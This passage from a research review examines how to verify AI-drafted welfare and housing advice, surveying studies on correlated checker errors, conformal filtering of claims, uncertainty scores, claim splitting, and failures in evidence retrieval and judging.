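A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for models judging claims from memory. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements, and the average correlation between the models' answers was 0.25. They warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text written by another. Other studies are consistent with this warning. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on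 problems in areas such as maths, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers.

Buying the checker from a different company may help less than expected. When Gorbett and colleagues measured the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it did not fall at all with a second way of reading the activity. Accuracy mattered more, so a service should prefer a more accurate checker to one from a different family. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

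Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller among recent models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges of whether AI-written work met set requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Judges that rarely err would share even fewer mistakes by chance, so this low overlap does not make their errors independent.

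Using several checkers and taking a vote runs into the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one short text followed from another, which is close to what a checker's judge does. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel's majority was no better than the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the accuracy might be higher on plainly worded benefit rules.

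These studies involved no advice questions, and in most of them the models had no source to consult. Reading the right passage should reduce the correlation somewhat, because a checker that would otherwise give a figure as £500 can read £250 on the page. It won't help if the page is out of date, or if the checker runs the same faulty search as the drafting model. A service should therefore measure how often its checker misses errors from its own drafting model, and measure this again whenever it changes either model.

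Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no labelled errors. The service gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "she has to repay the money" and "she does not have to repay the money", as separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the material. In most of the rest, at least one model had confidently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which a consistency test cannot detect.

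### Removing claims to meet a target

Some researchers want more than a measured error rate: they want to choose one in advance and have the system keep to it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a way of doing this called conformal factuality control. It works in four steps:

1. A model gives every claim a score for how likely it is to be correct.
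2. People label the claims in a set of past answers, the calibration set, as right or wrong.
3. For each of these answers, the system finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every wrong claim. It sorts the cut-offs and picks one high enough for the chosen target. With 99 answers and a target of 95%, it picks the 95th lowest.
4. In each new answer, the system deletes all claims that score below that cut-off.

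If α is the chosen error level, such as 0.05, the guarantee is

P(every claim left in the new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

If the new answer comes from the same mix as the 99 labelled calibration answers, its lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It is therefore at or below the chosen cut-off at least 95% of the time. This holds however good or bad the scores are, but the calibration answers and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

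The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that any one answer is correct. An empty answer also counts as correct, since nothing in it is false. The guarantee therefore holds even when the scores are poor, but the system has to delete more claims.

In their own tests, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping roughly half of the claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports much worse results for answers that need evidence from several searches, each building on the last. Advice work is similar, since a question about benefits may lead to one about rent, but the study used general-knowledge questions. Rehman and Yeh tested each of two small models from 2024 on three sets of 60 questions, using half of each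 set for calibration and half for testing.

| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim, counting empty ones | 55.6–76.0% | 88.7–91.3% | 95.8–97.2% |
| Claims kept | All | 19.7–60.3% | 4.4–31.1% |
| Answers with at least one claim left | All | 32.0–78.0% | 9.7–51.4% |

The method roughly met its targets, but mostly by deleting text. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on one question set, fewer than one answer in ten had any text left at the 95% target, and only 71.7% of those were fully supported.

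Two features of the study probably made the losses worse. With only 30 calibration answers, the 95% target requires the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so one wrong claim with a high score can cause most of the text to be removed. The score also measured only how closely a claim resembled a retrieved passage relevant to the question. The savings claim with £500 in place of £250 would probably score very well, because only the figure differs from the right passage. The model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, so the reported support rates may include errors it missed.

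A better score would reduce the trade-off between missing errors and flagging too many claims. The illustrative checker in the worked example would miss no errors in about 94% of drafts while flagging only 7% of claims.

### When the rules or the questions change

Suppose a service calibrated its system just before Section 21 evictions ended for private tenants. Its experts would have labelled "Your landlord can evict you without giving a reason" as correct. After the change, a model trained earlier would still score that claim highly, and so would a checker that found an old page. The claim would pass the cut-off, and the 95% guarantee would no longer apply. The output would not show that the guarantee had lapsed, so the service would have to label new answers after every relevant change in the law.

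A change in the mix of questions can also change the share of filtered answers that are fully correct, even when the rules stay the same. Suppose the filtered answers are fully correct for 98% of benefit questions and 80% of housing questions. With five benefit questions for every housing question, the average is 95%. If a new housing law makes the two equally common, the average falls to 89%. Even before the change, tenants were getting a poor service that the average didn't show.

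*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting a separate cut-off for each group of questions. The guarantee then holds within each group, but small groups get stricter cut-offs and lose more text. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers per group, and with only 19 the system must again use the highest cut-off. An earlier method, in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), keeps more claims by giving a weaker guarantee on some questions. Noh and colleagues consider that unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed guarantee.

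In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the calibration claims differ from the claims being filtered, using biographies, maths problems and search questions. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. A service that changed its drafting model without recalibrating would run the same risk. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy but left many more answers empty.

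### Why a flag is safer than a deletion

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the claims that remain. If the system deletes the one-month limit from a draft about challenging a benefit decision, the remaining text is correct, but the client may miss the deadline. Exceptions and warnings are at particular risk of deletion if they appear in fewer source passages than the main rule. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question, which the guarantee does not cover.

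A service can use the same calculation to flag claims below the cut-off instead of deleting them. The same proof then shows that at least 95% of drafts will have no wrong claim among the unflagged ones, as long as the calibration set stays current. Flagging keeps advice that deletion would remove, but it could give the supervisor much more to read. With Rehman and Yeh's scores, the checker would flag 69% to 96% of claims.

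### Scores that need no source

Claim-level uncertainty scores estimate whether a claim is right without looking anything up. The usual method is to put the same question to the model several times and see how often the other answers support the claim. If the draft says £500 but most of the repeated answers say £250, the claim gets a low score. In its simplest form,

score(claim) = average probability that a repeated answer supports the claim

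*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores on biographies and on facts about science and geography, using five models from 2024 and 2025. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would get 0.5, and perfect ranking would get 1. The best method in each test got between 0.67 and 0.80. The simple score above was always within 0.01 of the best, and using more than five repeated answers added almost nothing. With five repeated answers, checking a draft of 18 claims takes five more drafts, one call to split the original into claims, and 90 comparisons by a small model.

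These scores are too weak to replace source checking. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 that catches 80% of the errors would also flag about 36% of correct claims. If 30 of 1,000 claims were wrong, only about 6% of the flags would point to real errors. Most of the scores were also poorly calibrated, so a supervisor could not read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct.

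Repeated answers also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and identifies them by drawing 15 further answers and checking that all of them repeat the mistake. Outdated law is likely to produce such errors, because a model that learned the old eviction rules may state those rules every time. Giving the model trusted sources could make its answers more consistent without making them more correct, since every answer would be based on the same page. Bouchard and colleagues tested models without sources, so their figures may not apply to drafts written from retrieved passages.

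The scores are most useful when the sources don't cover a claim. In the savings example, the checker can only report that it found nothing on how long decisions take. If the repeated answers give two weeks, five weeks and two months, the model was probably guessing, and the supervisor can delete the claim or look it up first. A claim marked "supported" that has a low score may also deserve a second look, because the judge may have overlooked a condition. A high score is not a reason to remove a flag, since a model can be consistently wrong.

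Bouchard and colleagues also tried deleting the claims with the lowest scores. Removing half the claims from one model's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. They warn that readers may trust such a text too much, because it seems more confident and hides the model's uncertainty. Their software therefore also reports the original answer and the score of every claim, including the removed ones.

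## Tests of splitting answers into claims

If the list of claims leaves out an error in the answer, such as a wrong exception to a rule, the checker will neither search for evidence on it nor judge it. Several studies measure how much splitting helps or harms by changing how a text is split and comparing the verdicts. All of them used material from outside advice work, such as Wikipedia sentences, news rumours and chatbot answers to general questions.

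Many of these tests report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good texts that the checker passes and the share of bad texts that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The tests usually score a single verdict on the whole text, so the results do not show whether the checker flags the right sentences. Splitting also shows a supervisor where an error is, so a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable.

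### When splitting helps and when it hurts

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three ways of splitting text with not splitting it. FActScore's method is meant to produce the smallest possible facts, and VeriScore's to produce statements that can be checked. The third method comes from WiCE, a collection of claims from Wikipedia. The tests used 382 claims from WiCE, 400 political claims, 184 ChatGPT answers and 396 longer answers from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The judges were two small models trained to compare texts, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and a small general model, GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger judges exist now, so the pattern in the results is more useful than the exact figures.

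| Balanced accuracy | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore as judge | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck as judge | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck as judge | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the methods improved the results of AlignScore, the weaker judge, by about two points, but all three worsened MiniCheck's by three to nine points. On the ChatGPT answers, which were about twice as long, two of the methods improved MiniCheck's results slightly. FActScore's method produced nearly nine claims per answer, compared with about five for the others, and did worst with both judges.

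Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to judge than a long text, but every extra claim needs its own search, which can go wrong, and the splitting adds mistakes too. In slightly simplified notation,

gain from splitting = A(claims) × (1 − E) − A(text) × (1 − e)

Here A is the judge's accuracy on the short claims or on the whole text, e is the chance that a single search spoils the result, and E is the combined chance that the splitting or any of the searches does so. In an invented example, e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak judge gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of short claims right, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong judge gets 88% and 93% right, splitting lowers its accuracy from about 84% to 79%. The researchers did not measure e or E, so the formula explains the pattern, but a service can't use it to predict its own results.

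They tested the idea by varying the length of the texts. In the most detailed test, they joined between one and nine statements from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims. For a single statement, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims was no larger than the number of sentences in the text. The savings example is at that limit, with five claims from five sentences.

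Hu and colleagues also looked at cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The splitter had left something out, used vague wording, produced needless fragments or changed the meaning. A benefit rule with "only if" could suffer in two of these ways:

> The department may accept a request after the one-month deadline only if the client has a good reason.

A poor splitter could turn "The department may accept a request after the one-month deadline if the client has a good reason" into "The department may accept a request after the one-month deadline" and "The client has a good reason". The first claim omits the condition. The second states the condition as a fact about the client, which no trusted source could support, so the checker would wrongly flag a correct sentence.

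Checking and correcting the split can undo some of this damage. When the researchers had a model look for these errors and correct them, FActScore's result on the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting.

### Matching the evidence to each claim

Even a good split may not help if every claim comes with the same evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each claim. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then judged whether each full rumour was true or false.

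| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all its evidence, without splitting | 0.564 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Claims with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
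| Claims with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

Splitting produced a clear gain, about six points, only when the evidence was matched to each claim and the verdicts were correct, and no working checker can count on correct verdicts. With the model's own verdicts, the gain shrank to three points, which is within the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated all the evidence for every claim and used the model's own verdicts, the result was 13 points lower than without splitting. Splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts also lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 fact-checks from many fields, but made no clear difference on 163 claims about COVID-19.

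Searching separately for each claim is meant to give the judge matched evidence. But people chose the passages in this study, and a search engine will choose them less well. If it returns the same general page on Universal Credit for every claim in a draft, the check will be close to the study's repeated-evidence condition.

Akhter and colleagues also examined which wrong verdicts do the most harm. They compared Qwen with a small network trained for the task, which was clearly worse at judging single claims. It left 35% of them undecided, compared with 16% for Qwen, and recognised only 4% of the false ones as false, compared with 31%. Yet when each claim had its own evidence, verdicts on full rumours were almost as good using the small network's claim verdicts (0.584) as using Qwen's (0.596). The researchers conclude that an undecided verdict does less harm than a wrong one. The evidence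 for this is thin, because they compared only two models and the small network's results varied widely between runs.

The conclusion does fit the supervisor's situation, because an undecided claim still gets a flag. But these flags give the supervisor more to read. If a judge left 35% of claims undecided, a draft of 18 claims would get about six flags for that reason alone.

### How good the splits are now

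Before testing their uncertainty scores, Bouchard and colleagues checked by hand how Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, had split 15 answers into 410 claims. Two of the researchers found that 13 claims (3.2%) were unclear without their context and that the model had left out three others. One claim misstated its answer, so 99.8% were faithful, meaning that they matched what the answer said, whether or not it was true. The biographies and the science and geography texts in this study probably contain far fewer exceptions than benefit rules do.

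A larger test had less encouraging results. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on 396 Bing Chat answers in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, the paper that introduced Claimify. They measured whether each claim follows from the text, how much of the checkable information the claims cover, and whether missing context affects the result of the check.

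| Splitter | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information covered | Claims without a harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 81% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78–79% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78–79% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78–79% |

DnD, which splits and rewrites in one instruction, covered the most checkable information but was the least faithful. VeriScore was the most faithful but left out almost half of the checkable information. Claimify had the best balance but still left out about 12%. If errors were spread evenly over a draft, Claimify would miss about one in eight before the search began. The researchers designed both Claimify and the tests, and a language model did most of the scoring, although they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample they checked by hand.

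The 12% doesn't necessarily contradict the three missing claims in the audit by Bouchard and colleagues, because the two studies counted differently. In the audit, people read fairly plain answers and noted the claims they thought were missing. In the Claimify test, a model broke each sentence into small pieces of information and checked whether the claims included each one. Claimify also drops sentences whose meaning it can't determine, which were 3.2% of the sentences in this test.

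To test for lost context, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They searched for evidence on each version and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. For 5% of claims, the short version failed and the fuller one passed, which would give a supervisor a false alarm. For about 7%, the short version passed and the fuller one failed, so an error could get through. Some of these differences may be due to the two searches finding different pages rather than to missing context.

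Dates show how an error can get through in this way:

> Since 1 May 2025, private landlords in England have needed a reason to evict a tenant.

The year should be 2026. If the splitter drops the date, the claim becomes "Private landlords in England need a reason to evict a tenant". The sources support that claim, so the check doesn't flag the wrong year in the draft. An adviser might then tell someone who was evicted in January 2026 that the landlord had needed a reason. A draft can also omit the date, and Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may not detect this.

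### Training the splitter to suit the judge

Since judges differ in how much detail they can handle, Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter to work with one particular judge, MiniCheck. After learning from a larger model's examples, the splitter practised on new sentences and received a reward for each attempt, based on the format, a quality checklist and the judge's verdict. The checklist covered matters such as whether a claim kept all its necessary qualifiers. The part for the verdict was

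reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's combined probability that the sentence is supported, and y is 1 if it really is supported and 0 if not. Claims that lead to a confident correct verdict earn nearly 1, claims that leave the judge at 50% earn 0.75, and claims that lead to a confident wrong verdict earn almost nothing.

Training the splitter raised F1 modestly, from 69.2% to 71.8% averaged over six tests, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's method. The trained splitter was best on average, but not on the ChatGPT or Bing Chat answers. When training rewarded only the format and the verdict, without the larger model's examples or the checklist, the splitter learned to write fewer and broader claims, and its F1 on the ChatGPT answers fell from 68.6% to 64.9%.

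Magomere and colleagues also paired the trained splitter with a judge it had not been trained for. F1 was still higher than with the untrained splitter in five of the six tests, but it was lower on the Bing Chat answers, at 18.7% compared with 24.9%. A service that trains a splitter for its judge would therefore have to test it again with any new judge.

The Bing Chat answers, with about 31 claims each, are the closest of these texts to a long advice draft, and they were hard for every method. With its own judge, the trained splitter led to the right verdict on 61% of the good answers and only half of the bad ones, which is little better than guessing. A method that hardly split the answers caught 8% of the bad ones, yet its reported F1 was higher than the trained splitter's (67.6% compared with 59.2%). A service that chose a splitter by F1 alone could therefore pick one that misses almost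 all the bad answers.

### When each piece has support but the rule does not

Splitting can also hide an error that is plain in the original sentence:

> The department can recover a Universal Credit overpayment unless it caused the overpayment itself.

Suppose an answer says that the department can recover a Universal Credit overpayment unless the department caused it. This is wrong, because the department can recover the money even after its own mistake. But a splitter might produce "The department can recover a Universal Credit overpayment" and "The department sometimes causes overpayments". The sources support both claims, and neither includes the false exception.

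*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tests a fix for this kind of failure. The system divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each part. It then checks whether any of the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim. If the result differs from the verdict based on the parts, the system changes the verdict. The table gives the accuracy of three fairly small models on 1,000 short claims from FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia topics.

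| Model | Without splitting | Split into parts | Split, then checked against the full claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% |

The researchers ran the same comparison on three other sets of claims. Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and claim set, and the repair recovered about 53% of the loss in those ten.

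Accuracy alone makes the unsplit method look better than it is. Dey and Collomosse also measured how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict supports the full claim. On one set of claims with evidence from several documents, Llama without splitting was right 67.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that supported the full claim. With splitting and the repair, accuracy fell to 53.8%, but that share rose to 68.1%. This matters to a supervisor who opens the passage to see why the checker accepted a claim.

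The fixed list of questions caused much of the loss of accuracy. When the researchers let the models split claims freely into small facts, accuracy on FEVER was 87.2% for Qwen and 93.3% for Gemma, close to or above the results without splitting. They conclude that the problem is the rigid form rather than splitting itself. Their figures support this for short claims, but on one set of longer claims, free splitting still lowered Qwen's accuracy by about five points.

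The repair would catch the false exception about overpayments if the search had found the passage on the department's own mistakes. It would not help with the savings example, where the passage about Helen supports the full claim and the exemption for home sales is in a different regulation. Dey and Collomosse treat errors that depend on an omitted condition as a separate problem that their method does not solve.

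### Hidden presuppositions

A claim can also take something false for granted, and a splitter may carry the assumption over into every piece:

> The client can keep a Universal Credit overpayment only if she reports it within a month.

A checker that turned this into the question "How soon must she report the overpayment in order to keep it?" would search for a deadline without checking whether she can keep the money at all.

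Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". The question "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" presupposes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. In their method, a model turns the claim into questions, then rewrites any question that contains an assumption. This produces a chain of questions: Was there an Oscar in 1928? If so, did a Bollywood film win it? If so, which one? For the overpayment, the first question would be whether a client can keep the money.

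The paper reports tests of the method on biomedical claims and on the Wikipedia claims from WiCE, using three wordings of the judge's instructions. Turning claims into questions raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 4.4 points on the biomedical claims and by 1.0 to 4.8 points on the Wikipedia claims. Removing the presuppositions then added 0 to 1 point on the biomedical claims. On the Wikipedia claims, it lowered two of the three results, by 0.3 and 1.8 points, and raised the other by 0.5. These figures do not support the paper's statement that the step consistently improves performance.

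The researchers also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of assumptions. The test claims may contain few false assumptions. Clients' questions could well contain more, so rewriting the questions might help more in advice work than it did in these tests.

Splitting helped on the Wikipedia claims here, although it had hurt MiniCheck on claims from the same collection in the study by Hu and colleagues. Roy Dipta and Ferraro gave their model the full claim, the correct evidence and all the questions together, and asked for one verdict. The questions guided the model's reasoning without replacing the original claim, so a poor question could do less harm. This is a likely explanation for the different results, but not a certain one, because the models also differed.

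Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, propose extracting one claim at a time and using the verdicts so far to choose the next. Once a checker had found that the client can't keep the overpayment, it wouldn't need to look up the one-month condition. But it couldn't check all the claims in a draft at once, so the supervisor would probably wait longer.

### Where the tests agree

In the studies that varied the number of claims, accuracy fell both when the checker cut a text into tiny facts and when it left a long answer almost whole. For benefits advice, a sensible unit would be one rule together with its exceptions, conditions and dates, even if that makes some claims long. The results also favour searching separately for each claim and showing the judge both the claim and the sentence it came from.

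It is uncertain how much accuracy splitting adds with the best models of late 2026. The judge models in these studies were mostly small or are now old, and Hu and colleagues' reasoning implies that a stronger judge gains less from splitting. If so, the main reason to split answers in an advice service would be to show supervisors where an error is, a benefit these tests hardly measured.

None of these studies used advice answers. A service could partly fill that gap with little effort by using its own past drafts. It could collect sentences that contain "unless", "only if" or a date, make the condition in each one wrong, and run only the splitter on them. It could then measure the share of wrong conditions missing from the resulting claims, since no later search or judge could catch those errors.

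## Tests of finding evidence and judging it

Even with a good list of claims, a checker can fail because the search misses the passage that settles a claim or because the judge misreads that passage. A service would fix the first problem by improving its search or its sources and the second by changing the judge, so it needs to know which problem it has. An overall accuracy figure can't show this. The few studies that separate the two problems used encyclopedia, news, scientific and business material, and none involved advisers or supervisors.

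### Errors with the evidence in front of the judge

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to tell the two failures apart. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The FEVER 2.0 claims were written to trip up checkers, while the AVeriTeC claims were real-world claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The same model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, checked every claim twice.

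The first time, the search covered only about 50 passages for each of the two Wikipedia sets and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the one to ten questions and answers in which annotators had recorded their evidence. The second time, it covered 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia or, for each AVeriTeC claim, the archived web pages for that claim, which came to 55 million passages in total.

The test used tiny collections to make the search easy, so that most remaining errors had to come from later steps. Annotators had marked evidence for 228 of the 293 claims, and a single search gave the judge all of that evidence for 226 of them. The checker still got 78 claims wrong, including 56 for which the judge had the complete evidence.

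The most common of these errors was a verdict of "not enough information" on a claim that the evidence settled. This happened with 34 claims, and the judge had everything it needed for 33 of them. The judge itself returned that verdict for 15 of those 33. For the other 18, it reached a different verdict, usually the right one, but the validation rules changed it to "not enough information".

The judge's own 15 abstentions mostly involved a small step of reasoning. In one case, the judge saw no contradiction between a passage that described a film as science fiction and a claim that it was a horror film. In others, it did not divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. Advice answers constantly need such steps. Sources give the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit, and the judge has to compare £17,500 with that limit to confirm that a person with that amount can't get the benefit. A judge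 this literal would flag many correct claims that apply a rule to the client's figures.

Eight of the 18 replaced verdicts came from the rule that checks who said something and when. A list of reporting verbs triggers this rule, and the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" triggered it because the noun "states" matched a verb on the list. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

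Another five had the same contradiction as the Labor Day claim. The judge's verdict was "supported", although its reasoning was that the claim was false. In all five, the program could have recovered the right verdict from the judge's ratings of the individual passages. Eight of ten models that judged identical passages contradicted themselves in the same way, 27 times in total, and the passage ratings pointed to the right verdict in 19 of those cases.

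These errors are less serious for a supervisor than the accuracy figures suggest. Of the 23 affected AVeriTeC claims, 19 were false, so it was right to flag those 19 even though the verdict was wrong. If a program used the passage ratings to resolve contradictions like the Labor Day one, it would still flag the claim and would also show the supervisor the right reason.

The ten models abstained on between 8% and 38% of the claims that had a definite answer, marking them "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest share, at 8%, while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family had 13%, so a larger model would not necessarily abstain less. The researchers had not confirmed that the passages in this comparison were sufficient to judge the claims, so some abstentions may have been justified.

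### The same claims in full collections

Accuracy fell sharply when the search had to cover the full collections.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tiny collection | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, full collection | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 19.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 |

Evidence missed by the search accounts for little of the loss on the Wikipedia claims. With all of Wikipedia instead of the tiny collections, the complete evidence reached the judge for 109 claims, down from 127, but the checker was right on 101 of the 128 claims with evidence, the same number as before. Almost all of the loss was on the 65 claims that, according to the annotators, Wikipedia does not settle. The checker got 49 of these right with the tiny collections and only 14 with all of Wikipedia.

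The tiny collections held nothing relevant to 39 of those claims, so "not enough information" was an easy verdict. When the search covered all of Wikipedia, it could find pages on the subject, and the judge treated them as settling the claim. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "contradicted". The researchers did not check whether any of these verdicts were justified, so some may have been counted as errors because the labels were wrong.

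An advice service would worry more about this kind of error than about an abstention. In the savings example, a judge could accept a page about payment dates as support for the claim that decisions take two weeks, and the claim would go unflagged.

On AVeriTeC, finding the evidence was a larger part of the problem. Of the 99 claims with cited pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the collection, and only six had passages from every cited page reach the judge. The evidence also changed form, from answers that annotators wrote with the verdict in mind to ordinary web text. The 29-point fall therefore combines several effects.

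Searching again did not recover the loss. One method that writes its own list of questions and searches for each gave the judge different passages for about four claims in five, but it turned about as many right verdicts wrong as it corrected. An agent that chose its own searches needed eight to eleven model calls per claim. It did slightly better than a single search on two sets and worse on the third, but all these differences could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate. Its final passages also contained the complete evidence less often than those from a single search.

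The simplest method, asking the model whether anything is missing, gave the most favourable result, a gain of one to four points in one run, but it took more than twice as many model calls. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven gains in a comparison of judges that gather their own evidence, though on tests of general answer quality rather than claim checking.

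### A small library or a whole government website

An advice service can choose how many pages its checker searches. GOV.UK has hundreds of thousands of pages, but a much smaller selection can cover most everyday questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* drew its questions from 2,781 pages, which span all 16 topics on the site's home page. A library of that size lies between the two extremes that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, so their results don't show how accurate a checker would be when searching it.

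The tests suggest two advantages of a smaller library. A search has fewer similar passages to return instead of the right one, and a claim that the sources don't cover is more likely to be labelled "not enough information". However, more true claims will lack support, so the supervisor will get more false flags. A service with a large library could get some of the benefit by searching only its housing pages when it checks a housing claim.

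The judge's task is hard even with a small library, because a single government page often contains different rules for different readers. The CitizenQuery team gives the example of a page with one instruction for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens. The judge has to work out from the question which conditions apply, and the team thought this would take a sophisticated model. They avoided the problem by comparing answers with short reference answers prepared in advance. An advice service could prepare such answers for its most common questions, but not for unusual ones.

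Libraries also change, so Pavlíček and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of test claims, each with the exact passage that settles it, and rerunning the set after every update. A service would then see whether new pages had made old ones harder to find. The researchers have not tested this procedure.

A closed list also has a security advantage. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, and the CitizenQuery team rejected open web search partly because it might return false or malicious information. To plant such information in a closed list, an outsider would have to alter a page already on the list or get a new one accepted. The protection therefore depends on how well the service controls who can add and edit pages. None of the collections in the Pavlíček study contained text written to mislead a search, so the study does not measure how much protection a closed list gives.

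### How well stronger models judge

A model with 9 billion parameters is far from the best available. Stronger models catch most errors when they have the right source. In some tests, their main weakness is rejecting too many correct claims.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a long report with 624 citations. The researchers had put errors into about 60% of the claims, such as wrong dates, reversed meanings and exaggerated numbers. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest errors and nearly all of the reversed meanings. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited page supported, depending on the model. At those rates, a fully correct draft of 18 claims would get three to eight false flags.

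This may be partly because the models were instructed to reject anything "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". The test also used only one report, in which fewer than a fifth of the citations supported their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences between the models on factual support could have been due to chance.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them and six other models on 1,453 citations from scientific writing, each paired with the passage it relied on. The models had to label each citation as correct or identify which of nine types of error it contained.

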